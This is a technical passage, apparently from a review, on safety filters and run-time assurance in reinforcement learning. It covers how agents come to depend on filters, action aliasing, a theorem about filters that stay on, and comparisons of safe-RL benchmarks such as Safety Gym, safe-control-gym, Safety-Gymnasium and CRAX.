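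In 2D with the implicit simplex filter on, unpunished agents had an average return of 2.0, so they must have exceeded the speed limit rarely, if at all. For the punished agents, the only regular penalty was therefore the 0.001 points per intervention. They averaged 108 interventions per episode, which reduced their return by about 0.1 points, while docking added 1 point, so the penalty gave them little reason to stop relying on the filter.

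In 3D, with the same kind of filter on, unpunished agents averaged a return of −33. Only the speeding penalty can produce a return that low, so the filter must have let them exceed the speed limit. Punished agents would have incurred this much larger penalty during training, and in tests they triggered the filter about once in a thousand episodes. The size of the penalty may therefore explain the difference between 2D and 3D.

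On the pendulum, most agents kept the rod up in every test episode, with or without the filter. PPO agents trained with the filter had no interventions by the end of training, whether or not they were punished, so they did not depend on it.

PPO agents trained on corrected actions were an exception. With the filter on, they lasted all 200 steps and averaged 851 points, with about 28 interventions per episode. Without it, they averaged 65 steps and 307 points. SAC agents trained on corrected actions scored about 985 with or without it. A likely reason for the difference is that PPO's updates, unlike SAC's, assume that the agent's own policy chose the recorded action, which is false when the filter chose it.

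### Which filter and configuration did best

Hamilton and colleagues judged each configuration by how well its agents performed without the filter. Agents trained with punishment but no filter did best overall. Agents trained with both came second and often did better with PPO. The researchers recommend using both when an agent has to stay safe during training.

They preferred the explicit simplex filter to the others. A simplex filter waits until the last moment to intervene, so the agent explores more and collects more varied experience. Agents with minimal filters succeeded earlier in training but then took longer to reach a high return.

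Hamilton and colleagues also concluded that PPO benefits more than SAC from training with a filter, and that a well-designed reward matters more than safe exploration. The comparison between algorithms is weak for docking because SAC agents rarely docked in any configuration. They note that the reward values were chosen with PPO in mind.

Even the punished baseline agents spent about one step per episode over the speed limit when they flew without a filter, and their advantage depends on testing without one. With the explicit minimal filter on in 2D, agents trained with that filter docked in 96% of episodes and took 327 steps on average, while punished baseline agents docked in 68% and took 794. A developer who plans to keep the filter on would have good reason to choose the agents trained with it, even though they ranked lower when tested without it.

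### How a filter hides an agent's mistakes

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical account of a problem they call *action aliasing*, in which a minimal filter turns many different unsafe actions into the same safe one.

At the second step of the car example, the minimal filter replaces any proposal that brakes too gently with braking at 2.67 m/s². Proposals to accelerate at 5 m/s², coast or brake at 2 m/s² therefore all lead to the same position, speed and reward. Many algorithms, including SAC, train a second network, called a *critic*, to estimate the value of each action. The critic learns to give these proposals the same value, so training does not push the policy towards the safer ones. A simplex filter has the same effect because it replaces every rejected action with the backup controller's.

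Aliasing can also reduce performance while the filter is on. Markgraf and colleagues trained a critic for a single state of a simulated drone and then updated a policy 50 times. Without a filter, the policy found the best action, which was safe. With the filter, it never learned to propose a safe action, and the corrected action was not the best available. They add that an imperfect critic may reduce the problem, because its estimates are not completely flat.

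The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w × ‖u − u_safe‖²

Here u is the agent's proposal, u_safe is the filter's action and w is a weight. With w = 0.01, the car would lose about 0.59 points for proposing full acceleration but less than 0.005 for proposing to brake at 2 m/s², so the penalty gives the algorithm information about which proposal is closer to being safe. The ablation study used constant penalties per intervention, which would have been the same for both proposals. Markgraf and colleagues report that in earlier work, agents trained with proportional penalties often did better than those trained with constant penalties or none.

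Agents can sometimes learn to need fewer corrections from the task's reward alone. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an agent steered a drifting car while a filter corrected its choices. Early in training, the filter made large corrections, but the car still strayed so far from its path that episodes were cut short. Later, the agent proposed smoother paths and needed fewer corrections. The filter had not completely hidden the effects of bad proposals, which still lowered the agent's reward after correction. This evidence is thin because it comes from three episodes at different stages of training.

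### Training agents to work without the filter

Some researchers want to use the filter only during training, because it takes computing power and needs good information about the robot's surroundings. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines a filter based on control barrier functions with a safety reward. The reward penalises proposed actions that break the filter's condition, and also penalises the distance between the proposed and filtered actions.

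They tested each part separately on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. These are the success rates over 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Filter on at deployment | Filter off at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

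Agents trained with the run-time assurance filter as their only safety measure nearly always succeeded while it was on. When it was off, they did worse than agents trained with no safety measures, which had experienced collisions during training.

Combined training largely removed the dependence, but the safety reward seems to account for most of the improvement. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could be due to chance with 1,000 layouts. The filter may have helped more when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion. With the filter off, combined training then gave 91.7%, compared with 87.6% for the reward alone. The filter also prevented violations during training, which the reward can't do. But even after combined training, agents failed about seven times as often with the filter off as with it on.

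The team then trained a policy for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran it without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when the operator's command would have caused a collision. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, while a policy trained without the method tripped on them. These demonstrations show that the approach can work on a physical robot, but they don't provide a failure rate.

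A team of robots is a harder test, because each robot's safe actions depend on what the others do. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, used SAC and a minimal filter to train three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles. With the filter removed, 98.3% of episodes contained a collision. Every robot still reached its goal, so a score based on goals alone would not have reflected the collisions.

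Gadipudi and colleagues identify two causes. One is action aliasing. The other is that when a filter prevents near-collisions during training, the agent never learns how to get out of one.

The response to aliasing was to switch to an algorithm that learns only from the actions the robots actually carried out. Collisions then fell to 8% of episodes. But with 16 robots and two obstacles in the area, every episode had a collision.

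To supply the missing data, they generated artificial states in which robots were close to each other or to obstacles and getting closer. They used the filter to find a safe action in each state and trained the policy to imitate it. This eliminated collisions in the three-robot test, even with SAC. With 16 robots, the new algorithm had collisions in 7% of episodes and SAC in 13%. The missing near-collision states therefore seem to have mattered more than aliasing in this task.

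With the full method, robots that could sense only their immediate surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without the filter. In 17 of 18 flights with small physical drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

Gadipudi and colleagues also tested the reward from CBF-RL with several robots and local sensing, and found collisions in up to 44% of episodes. They ran the comparison themselves and used SAC where Yang and colleagues had used PPO, so a version tuned by Yang and colleagues might do better. The result is still a reason to doubt that a reward that worked for one robot will remove dependence on run-time assurance when there are several.

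### A theorem about filters that stay on

Oh and colleagues instead train with the filter and never remove it. They prove that, under certain conditions, the filter does not limit how well the agent can learn to perform.

The theorem is about a *perfect safety filter*, which changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the safe set, and always returns a safe one. Besides some technical conditions, the theorem assumes that:

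- every training episode starts in the safe set
- rewards are bounded, and neither the rewards nor the dynamics change over time
- a perfect filter exists and does not change over time

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent can propose anything, but only the filtered action has an effect. They then prove three claims:

1. The system stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the agent proposes.
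2. An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place.
3. If the learned policy is optimal in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together earn as much as the best policy that never breaks the constraint. If it is within some margin ε of optimal, the combination is within the same margin.

The first claim follows from the definition of the filter. The second holds because the filtered environment is still a Markov decision process with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards.

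The third claim depends on which actions the filter can return. At the second step of the car example, the agent can propose any acceleration from −5 to 5 m/s², and a perfect filter returns values from −5 to −2.67. Those are exactly the safe accelerations. The filter never returns an unsafe one, and the agent can obtain any safe one by proposing it. Choosing the best proposal therefore gives the same result as choosing the best safe action:

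max over all a of E[r(s, φ(s, a)) + γV(s′)] = max over safe a of E[r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here φ(s, a) is the action the filter returns in state s, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. The optimal value of every state must satisfy this kind of equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. Since the two sides are equal for any V, the filtered problem and the safety-constrained problem have the same optimal values.

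The argument fails if the filter is too cautious, because it then blocks some safe actions. Goodall's Hopper filter, which intervened at every step, is an extreme example. The convergence claim also covers only algorithms with a proof of convergence, and the neural networks that researchers train in practice usually don't meet the conditions of such proofs.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car. In Goal, the car drives to a target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a wall. In Circle, it follows a circle as fast as it can inside a square wall. They compared two learned filters. The explicit monitor used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. The implicit monitor simulated up to 100 steps of a fallback policy and checked whether the car could reach a standstill.

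Over five random seeds, the implicit filter had no violations during training. The explicit filter had some because its estimates were imperfect, but it had fewer than either of two methods without a filter: SAC with episodes that ended at a violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which uses a cost budget.

Agents trained with filters matched or exceeded the returns of both alternatives. In Circle, the agent with the implicit filter learned faster and reached a higher return than the others. Driving fast in Circle often means hitting the wall, and the filter kept the agent from wasting experience on crashes. In Goal, the direct route is often safe, so the filter affected learning speed less.

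The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. They exclude any failures during the earlier training of the filter's fallback policy, which took two million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the task policy. This extra training may be worthwhile because one filter can serve many tasks on the same machine, but it requires a simulator.

### Why the theorem and the ablation study are compatible

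The theorem applies to the policy and filter together, whereas the dependence results come from testing the policy alone. An agent can therefore be optimal under the theorem and still depend completely on the filter. For example, a policy that outputs full acceleration all the way to the wall can be optimal if the filter's corrections are the best safe actions, but the same policy drives into the wall when the filter is removed.

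A fairer comparison uses the ablation results with the filter on. In 2D, agents trained with a filter usually did better than punished baseline agents tested with the same filter, as one might hope from the theorem. In 3D, unpunished agents trained with one of the three usable filters docked in only 50% to 68% of episodes, while punished baseline agents tested with those filters docked in 81% to 90%. Training with the filters had evidently failed to find better policies that were available.

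This doesn't refute the theorem, which describes the best policy in the filtered environment but not how much training it takes to find it. At least one of the 3D filters was also imperfect and let agents exceed the speed limit. For developers, though, the 3D results suggest that a good filter and an ordinary learning algorithm may still produce a poor agent.

### Policies that cooperate with their filter

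An agent can benefit from training with the filter if the filter will stay on after deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four-legged robots in a touchdown game. Two robots start at opposite ends of a small field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

One team first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make a robot fail. They then trained policies to play a game with the filter active, and kept the same filter on after training. The reward did not penalize interventions. The team writes that the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

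Wu and colleagues compared these policies with four others trained without a filter, using instead penalties, cost budgets or episodes that ended at a violation. They also tested each of the four with the filter added only at deployment. In simulation, the policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games and avoided violations in 90.0%.

Adding the filter late made the other policies safer but barely more competitive. Their safe rates rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, and one reached 91.5%. Their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points, and the highest was only 53.5%. These policies kept proposing actions that the filter rejected, and the frequent corrections disrupted their play.

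In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter only after training could lower the win rate. The strongest of the four policies won 68.1% of its games without the filter and 46.0% with it, while its safe rate hardly changed. Policies trained with the filter won 77.5%.

The team also ran the attacker-and-defender game on a physical robot against a human. As attacker, the robot scored in seven of ten trials and avoided violations in eight. The best alternative, which had no filter, scored in five and avoided violations in six. Ten trials are too few for a precise comparison, but the result agrees with the simulations.

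Wu and colleagues extend the theorem of Oh and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this paper, to two-player games. In principle, perfect filters again do not reduce performance. If neither player could gain by changing strategy in the filtered game, neither could gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. The learned filter was imperfect, since violations occurred in about one game in ten.

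*FAITH* (2026) takes the same approach with a single agent. It trains a policy with the filter active and no safety term in the task reward. It then deploys the policy with that filter, so the policy has already adapted to the filter's interventions.

### What a gym without run-time assurance cannot reveal

A developer who will deploy an agent with a filter needs to know how the two perform together, and a score from an ordinary gym, which has no filter, can be badly misleading. In 2D docking without a filter, success rates were similarly low for the baseline agents (27%) and the agents trained with the implicit simplex filter (34%). With the filter on, the rates were 73% and 92%. A score without the filter can also be too high. The attacker-and-defender policy's win rate fell by 22 points when the filter was turned on.

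An ordinary gym also can't show how often the filter will have to act. With the implicit simplex filter on, punished baseline agents docked in 91% of 2D episodes, and agents trained with the filter docked in 92%. But the filter intervened on fewer than one step per episode for the punished baseline agents, compared with 137 for the agents trained with it. On a real spacecraft, such frequent intervention could cause extra wear on the thrusters and constant reliance on a component meant for emergencies.

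A gym whose filter is always on would also leave out how agents perform without it. The two groups of agents appear equally capable with the filter on, but with it off, one docks in 93% of episodes and the other in 34%. To find out what will happen if the filter fails, researchers have to test the same agent both ways and record violations as well as success.

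## Which benchmarks have added constraints or run-time assurance?

To compare an agent's constraint violations with its safety filter on and off, researchers need a benchmark that has both constraints and a filter. Since 2017, several groups have built benchmarks with at least one of these. Most report violations, but only two, one from the University of Toronto and one from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, came with safety filters separate from the learning algorithm.

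### A hidden score for safety

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind built *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid. As Ray and colleagues describe it, the agent receives a reward, while a hidden performance function measures whether it does the task safely. An agent can therefore get a high return and a poor safety score. Because the agent never receives the hidden score, it can't train on it as it could on a cost signal.

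The puzzles cover several safety problems, including whether an agent lets people interrupt it. Only one measures safe exploration. In it, the agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water.

### A cost at every step

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym with their 2019 paper on constraints. It uses the OpenAI Gym interface and the MuJoCo physics simulator. Users can choose one of three robots to move around a cluttered floor: Point, which turns and drives forwards or backwards; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The robot has to reach a series of target positions in the Goal task, press the highlighted button in Button, and move a box to a target in Push.

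The constraints limit what the robot may touch or enter. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should avoid. Vases are fragile blocks, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button is also a violation.

Each combination of robot and task has three levels. The nine environments at level 0 have no constraints and are for debugging. The other 18 have constraints, with more obstacles at level 2 than at level 1. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one path.

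`step` returns the same four values as in OpenAI Gym. The cost is in `info`, which has one entry for each kind of violation and another for the total. By default, the cost is 1 on a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 on any other step.

Safety Gym doesn't set a limit on total cost, because Ray and colleagues consider that the system designer's decision. Whoever builds the environment still has to decide which interactions add to the cost. In Level 1 of the Goal task, for example, the robot can hit a vase without adding to it.

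Safety Gym has no safety filter. It gives the agent simulated sensor readings, such as the distances to nearby objects, but no equations for predicting the result of an action. Some methods replace an unsafe action with the closest one predicted to be safe, and Ray and colleagues treat these as learning algorithms that a user might test in Safety Gym.

They also warn that such methods can be sensitive to how an environment scales its actions. Every action in Safety Gym runs from −1 to 1, so a filter that selects the closest safe action weighs a 0.1 change in steering the same as a 0.1 change in driving force, though one may disturb the robot's path much more than the other.

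### How Safety Gym compares agents

Ray and colleagues recommend three metrics. Two describe the final policy: its average return and its average total cost per episode. The third covers the whole of training:

cost rate = total cost during training / number of training steps

In their experiments, each episode lasted 1,000 steps and the budget was 25, so an agent that met the budget on average throughout training would have a cost rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025. At that rate, the Point robot would have spent 250,000 of its 10 million training steps in violation.

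The cost rate therefore records harm that the final policy's score leaves out, but Ray and colleagues acknowledge that it has weaknesses. A training run that swings between safe and dangerous behaviour can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and a bad start may barely affect the rate if the run is very long.

Any agent that exceeds the budget ranks below any agent that meets it. Of two agents that meet the budget, one ranks higher if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure.

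They tested five algorithms on all 18 constrained environments, with three random seeds for each. PPO and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, did not use the cost. Two more added the Lagrangian method, which adjusts a penalty during training, to PPO and TRPO respectively. The fifth was CPO, a version of TRPO that recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update.

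These are the average results at the end of training, where PPO's result in each environment counts as 1:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the budget | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with Lagrangian method | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian method | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

Suppose PPO averages 65 unsafe steps per episode in some environment, 40 over the budget. At the average ratios in the table, CPO would be about 24 steps over budget and the Lagrangian algorithms about one. The Lagrangian algorithms therefore rank higher under the comparison rule, although CPO's return was more than twice theirs.

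Ray and colleagues were surprised, because the 2017 paper that introduced CPO had found the opposite. Achiam was the lead author of that paper and a co-author of this one, so the researchers weren't favouring their own method. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors. But they left out a learned failure predictor used in the 2017 version and tuned all the algorithms by hand, so CPO might do better with the predictor or better tuning.

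The baselines also struggled with the constraints. Without the cost constraint, PPO and TRPO trained Doggo to walk and reach its targets. With the Lagrangian method, PPO earned almost no return on the Doggo environments, and TRPO earned about 5% of plain PPO's return. CPO exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than plain PPO did.

One reason for this difficulty is that standard algorithms that don't store past experience have to keep violating a constraint to learn about it. Ray and colleagues therefore suggest more work on algorithms that store past experience or use a model of the environment.

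### Equations that a filter can use

The next benchmark, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), mainly adds a model of each system, so that reinforcement learning can be compared with methods from control engineering, which usually start from a system's equations of motion. The systems are a pole on a cart, a quadrotor drone that only moves up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The controller has to hold the system steady or make it follow a path.

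The interface extends OpenAI Gym's. When an episode starts, `reset` returns the equations of motion, the objective and any constraints as symbolic formulas, which a program can differentiate or evaluate for any state. After each action, `step` adds the current value of each constraint to `info`. Users can constrain the state, such as the angle of the pole, and the control input, such as the thrust of a motor.

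Yuan and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to give a learning agent prior knowledge of the dynamics through the Gym interface. In their comparison of safety benchmarks, AI Safety Gridworlds, Safety Gym and Google's Real-World RL Suite all had state constraints, but none supplied symbolic equations.

The up-and-down drone shows why this matters for a filter. Its equation of motion is

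upward acceleration = T/m − g

where T is the thrust, m is the mass and g is gravity. Suppose the motors can produce a thrust of twice the drone's weight, so they can slow a fall at 9.8 m/s². A drone falling at 5 m/s then needs 5²/(2 × 9.8) ≈ 1.3 metres to stop. If the safety constraint is to stay off the ground, the drone can still recover at a height of 2 metres but not at 1 metre.

A filter can compute this before the drone moves, because the benchmark supplies both the equation and the constraint. A cost signal like Safety Gym's would register a problem only when the drone hit the ground.

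safe-control-gym can also make those equations wrong. It can change the mass of the drone or the length of the pole, add noise to the actions or observations, and push the system with outside forces. Researchers can therefore test a filter under the kind of error that sent the car into the wall on a wet road.

Adding constraints and disturbances slows the simulation only a little. On a laptop, the cart-pole ran 24.7 times faster than real time without them and 22.4 times faster with them. For the planar drone, the figure fell from 9.3 to 7.6. Computing time is therefore a weak reason to leave constraints out of tasks this small.

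### The Toronto safety filters

Yuan and colleagues describe two kinds of filter that use the supplied equations: a predictive filter and one that uses a control barrier function. A May 2025 copy of the project's documentation, ecosyste.ms' *safe-control-gym*, lists a third, which adds a neural network to the control barrier function. Such a network can learn to correct for errors in the equations.

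The barrier filter works only if the safe set defined by its barrier function lies inside the constraint set, so a user who tightens a constraint may have to find a new barrier function.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much of the time each method violated the constraints on the cart-pole. Plain PPO improved with training but remained less safe than a barrier filter that learned from data. They also tested PPO with a *safety layer*, which learns approximate constraints from data and uses them to correct the agent's actions. After training, PPO with the safety layer was about as safe as the barrier filter but had needed many more examples. The barrier filter had an advantage because it started with the cart-pole's equations.

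In one drone task, the path went outside the constraints, so no controller could complete it perfectly. PPO with a safety layer had trouble balancing following the path with satisfying the constraints. A controller that combined the equations with learned corrections found a compromise and violated the constraints less than a standard controller with inaccurate equations. A task like this is useful for testing run-time assurance because a good filter should leave the path when following it would violate a constraint.

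The filters come in the same package as the environments but in a separate folder, so a researcher can use an environment with or without a filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Bejarano and colleagues used a predictive filter while PPO learned to fly a simulated drone, then tested the policies on a real Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. A policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly and followed its path better than one trained without it, which followed the path poorly once the filter began to correct it. The four-legged robots in the touchdown game showed the same pattern.

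### Aircraft and spacecraft with run-time assurance

Ravaioli and colleagues introduced the Air Force Research Laboratory's benchmarks in 2022, along with their criticism of existing gyms. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems* describes a framework with safety constraints, standard evaluation metrics, and software interfaces for run-time assurance, with basic filters included.

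*SafeRL*, the documentation by Cunningham, McCarroll and colleagues, describes two kinds of task. In one, *rejoin*, the agent must fly a wingman into a region defined by the position and heading of a lead aircraft, and stay there. The agent controls throttle and heading in the 2D version, plus roll and the angle of climb or descent in the 3D version.

The other task is *docking*, which the ablation study also used. The spacecraft has 1-newton thrusters, and the environment calculates its motion with the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation of how two nearby orbiting spacecraft move relative to each other. Because the equations are linear, a filter can predict the spacecraft's motion more easily.

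Users define the vehicles, observations and rewards in configuration files, so researchers can share the exact version of a task. The environments work with any learning library that supports the Gym interface.

The documentation also warns that 3D docking "does not currently train to successful completion". This probably applies to the default settings at the time and not to the task itself, because the punished baseline agents in the ablation study by Hamilton and colleagues docked in about 80% to 90% of 3D episodes without a filter. That study used reward values from an early stage of the environments' development, which differ from the published ones. Defaults that don't train successfully are still a serious limitation for a benchmark, because most newcomers start with them.

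The laboratory has since split the work into several packages. PyPI's *Run Time Assurance* describes a library with general versions of the four types of filter: explicit and implicit, each in simplex and minimal form. The user supplies the constraints and a function that calculates the next state, two of the main things a standard gym doesn't expose. An implicit or simplex filter also needs a backup controller, so a new application still takes some engineering.

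According to Safety's *Run-time-assurance*, a record of the library's changes, version 1.18.0 began to track which constraints cause the filter to intervene. If a spacecraft's filter acts 100 times in an episode, a researcher can see whether the agent kept approaching too fast or kept breaking some other limit.

PyPI's *safe-autonomy-sims* describes the newer environments, which use Gymnasium and PettingZoo, a similar interface for several agents. They include docking and a set of inspection tasks, in which one spacecraft flies around another until it has seen enough sunlit points on the other's surface. In the harder versions, the agent also has to aim its sensor.

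Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with run-time assurance on a spacecraft inspection task in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*. The newer package's description includes no aircraft rejoin task, so its environments cover only spacecraft.

### More tasks with costs

Safety-Gymnasium (2023) is a rebuilt and much larger version of Safety Gym. It keeps the original robots and tasks and adds a race car, a four-legged "ant", camera-based tasks, multi-agent tasks, and robot hands that throw and catch objects. It also adds speed limits to the standard MuJoCo robots, including Walker2D. Researchers already used such limits, but they had no official library for them and calculated the cost from data in `info`.

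Its main change to the interface is that `step` returns the cost separately. As *Safety-Gymnasium* documents, the call has six return values:

`obs, reward, cost, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)`

A program that expects Gymnasium's five values will stop with an error, so its author has to decide what to do with the cost. In Safety Gym, the same program would have run normally and ignored it. Gymnasium's developers had forced a similar decision when they split the `done` flag.

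The sixth value also makes Safety-Gymnasium incompatible with ordinary Gymnasium wrappers, so the library includes converters that let a researcher move the cost into `info`, apply the wrappers, and then restore the cost as a separate value. Every environment also has a five-value version for use with standard software.

Safety-Gymnasium supplies neither symbolic equations nor a safety filter. Oh and colleagues had to make their own filters for its tasks.

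*GUARD* (Zhao et al., 2023) extends the Safety Gym approach to more kinds of robot, including robot arms and a drone, and provides its own implementations of safe learning algorithms. Some of these algorithms add a learned safety layer that corrects actions it predicts will be unsafe before they reach the robot. The layer can work like a filter, but it is part of those algorithms rather than the environment, which only reports a cost.

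*SafeOR-Gym*, which Ramanujam and colleagues released in 2025, contains nine constrained environments from outside robotics. They are planning and scheduling problems from operations research, in areas such as electricity generation and inventory management. Many decisions combine a yes-or-no choice with a quantity, such as whether to run a generator and how much power to produce. The environments report costs through OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms from the group behind Safety-Gymnasium.

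This table compares the seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | How it reports safety | Model for a filter | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) | Grid puzzles | Hidden performance score | No | No |
| Safety Gym (2019) | Robot navigation | Cost in `info` | No | No |
| safe-control-gym (2021) | Cart-pole and drones | Constraint values in `info` | Symbolic equations | Supplied in the same package |
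| Aerospace SafeRL (2022) | Aircraft rejoin and spacecraft docking | Constraints and standard metrics | Documented equations for docking | Interface and basic filters |
| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | Navigation, speed limits, vision and robot hands | Cost as a separate value | No | No |
| GUARD (2023) | Mobile robots, arms and a drone | Cost | No | Only as part of some algorithms |
| SafeOR-Gym (2025) | Planning and scheduling | Cost | Not through the interface | Not through the interface |

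### Which benchmarks are still in use

Safety Gym's software is obsolete. It was last updated on 19 November 2021, according to *Safety-Gymnasium*, and it needs a 2019 version of the MuJoCo interface. Safety-Gymnasium includes Safety Gym's tasks, but its developers fixed several bugs, so scores from the two may not be comparable.

Development of Safety-Gymnasium has slowed, but it is still popular. Its latest numbered release, 1.2.1, dates from August 2023. It requires exactly version 0.26.3 of Gymnasium, which has since reached 1.3.0, so researchers have to use an old version. Oh and colleagues used Safety-Gymnasium in 2025, and Gymnasium lists it under *Third-Party Environments*. By 2026, 571 people had marked it as a favourite on the page of PKU Alignment, the Peking University group that develops it, up from 478 in an earlier count.

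The two benchmarks with separate filters have been more active. ecosyste.ms recorded a change to safe-control-gym on 1 May 2025, and its later count showed that the benchmark's developers had accepted 14 sets of changes in a year. They have also added a drone that moves in all three dimensions. piwheels' *run-time-assurance* lists a new version of the Air Force filter library dated 12 September 2025. SafeOR-Gym is too new to have much of a maintenance record.

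### Were there only three environments with run-time assurance?

The 2021 safe-control-gym paper describes a predictive filter and a barrier filter that use the constraints and equations of the project's own environments. A researcher could already have used one of these filters to test PPO on the cart-pole when Hamilton and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to the best of their knowledge, the constrained pendulum and the 2D and 3D docking tasks were "the only ones provided with accompanying RTA".

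The statement is easier to defend if "accompanying" means built into the environment, because the Toronto filters are separate components that a researcher has to connect. But the Air Force laboratory now keeps its general filters in a separate library too, so this definition would exclude much of its newer work. The laboratory's shortest example for building the docking task loads the environment without choosing a filter or filter settings.

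The 2022 statement also omits the aircraft rejoin task, although two of its four authors, Dunlap and Hobbs, had worked on the Air Force benchmarks. This may be because the framework had an interface for run-time assurance in every task, but a finished filter only for docking. A researcher can add a filter through the interface, but still has to design one that keeps two aircraft apart.

The error doesn't affect the ablation results, but it means Hamilton and colleagues had more tasks to choose from than they thought. Their evidence about dependence on run-time assurance comes from a pendulum and two versions of the same docking problem. Repeating the study on the Toronto drones, whose mass and sensors can be made unreliable, would show whether the results also hold when the filter's model is wrong.

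Ravaioli and colleagues criticised the omission of constraints and run-time assurance, and researchers have gone much further in adding constraints. Five of the seven benchmarks report a cost or the value of each constraint at every step, and Safety-Gymnasium made the cost a standard return value. The fast simulator benchmark CRAX continued this work in 2026.

Run-time assurance has no equivalent standard. The six values that Safety-Gymnasium returns at each step include neither the action the simulator carried out nor a flag for intervention. Researchers who want a filter for its tasks have to build their own, as Oh and colleagues did, and these filters may differ in strictness or backup controller. Two agents trained on the same task may then score differently because of their filters. OpenAI Gym was meant to solve this kind of problem for environments.

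## How does the ranking of algorithms change when safety is measured?

Plain PPO had the highest return in 15 of 24 tests in CRAX, the fast benchmark with safety constraints from 2026. Among agents that stayed within the safety limit, it had the highest return in only two tests.

### Eight tasks and one cost limit

Tomilin and colleagues tested eight algorithms on eight tasks:

- **Goal:** a ball-shaped robot travels to a series of targets and avoids hazards.
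- **Circle:** the same robot circles a point as fast as it can without leaving a permitted area.
- **Push:** the robot pushes a block to a target and avoids hazards.
- **Velocity:** a humanoid runs forward under a speed limit.
- **Height:** a humanoid moves forward under a low ceiling.
- **Lift:** a six-legged robot walks without putting certain feet on the ground.
- **Pathway:** a two-legged robot walks along a path without stepping in hazard zones.
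- **Reach:** a robot arm reaches for a target without passing over hazards.

Each task has three difficulty levels, which makes 24 tests. In Height, for example, the ceiling drops from 1.3 metres to 1.15 and then to 1. In Lift, the number of forbidden feet rises from two to four.

Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm for 500 million steps on each test, with ten random seeds. They then averaged the results over 128 episodes and called a policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. This limit is the same for Reach, where an episode lasts 200 steps, and for Velocity, where it lasts 2,000, so it allows ten times as much cost per step in Reach.

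Plain PPO ignores the cost. PPOCost subtracts it from the reward, which amounts to a fixed penalty. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty during training, and PPO-PID does the same with damping. PPO-Sauté includes the remaining budget in the agent's input. P3O raises its penalty while the policy is over the limit and lowers it otherwise. FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy and bounds the expected cost. CRPO improves the return when the policy is under the limit and reduces the cost when it is over, without using a penalty.

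### How the ranking changes

These are the results over the 24 tests. Tomilin and colleagues report the second and third columns of numbers, and the other two are calculated from their results for each task.

| Algorithm | Highest return of all | Highest return among safe policies | Safe (cost below 25) | Cost below 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 15 | 2 | 3 (12%) | 3 |
| PPOCost | 1 | 1 | 12 (50%) | 12 |
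| PPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 2 | 23 (96%) | 24 |
| PPO-PID | 0 | 1 | 19 (79%) | 24 |
| PPO-Sauté | 3 | 1 | 6 (25%) | 6 |
| P3O | 1 | 8 | 17 (71%) | 21 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 6 | 20 (83%) | 23 |
| CRPO | 1 | 3 | 14 (58%) | 21 |

P3O rises from one first place to eight when safety is measured. PPO-Lagrangian was safe most often but seldom had the best return. On the hardest level of Reach, PPO-Lagrangian earned 18.5 points and FOCOPS earned 125.4, though both stayed under the safety limit.

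A yes-or-no test of safety doesn't distinguish small violations from large ones. All five of PPO-PID's failures had an average cost between 25.2 and 26.5, while PPOCost's ranged from 33.8 to 418. Algorithms like PPO-PID are designed to use the whole cost budget, so small errors can put them on either side of it. With a tolerance of two points, PPO-PID would pass every test and PPOCost would still fail half of them.

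PPOCost's results also show the trouble with fixed penalties. It used the same penalty on every task. On the easiest level of Velocity, PPOCost was too cautious, with an average cost of 1.0 and a lower return than PPO-Lagrangian, but on the easiest level of Push, its cost was 150.8.

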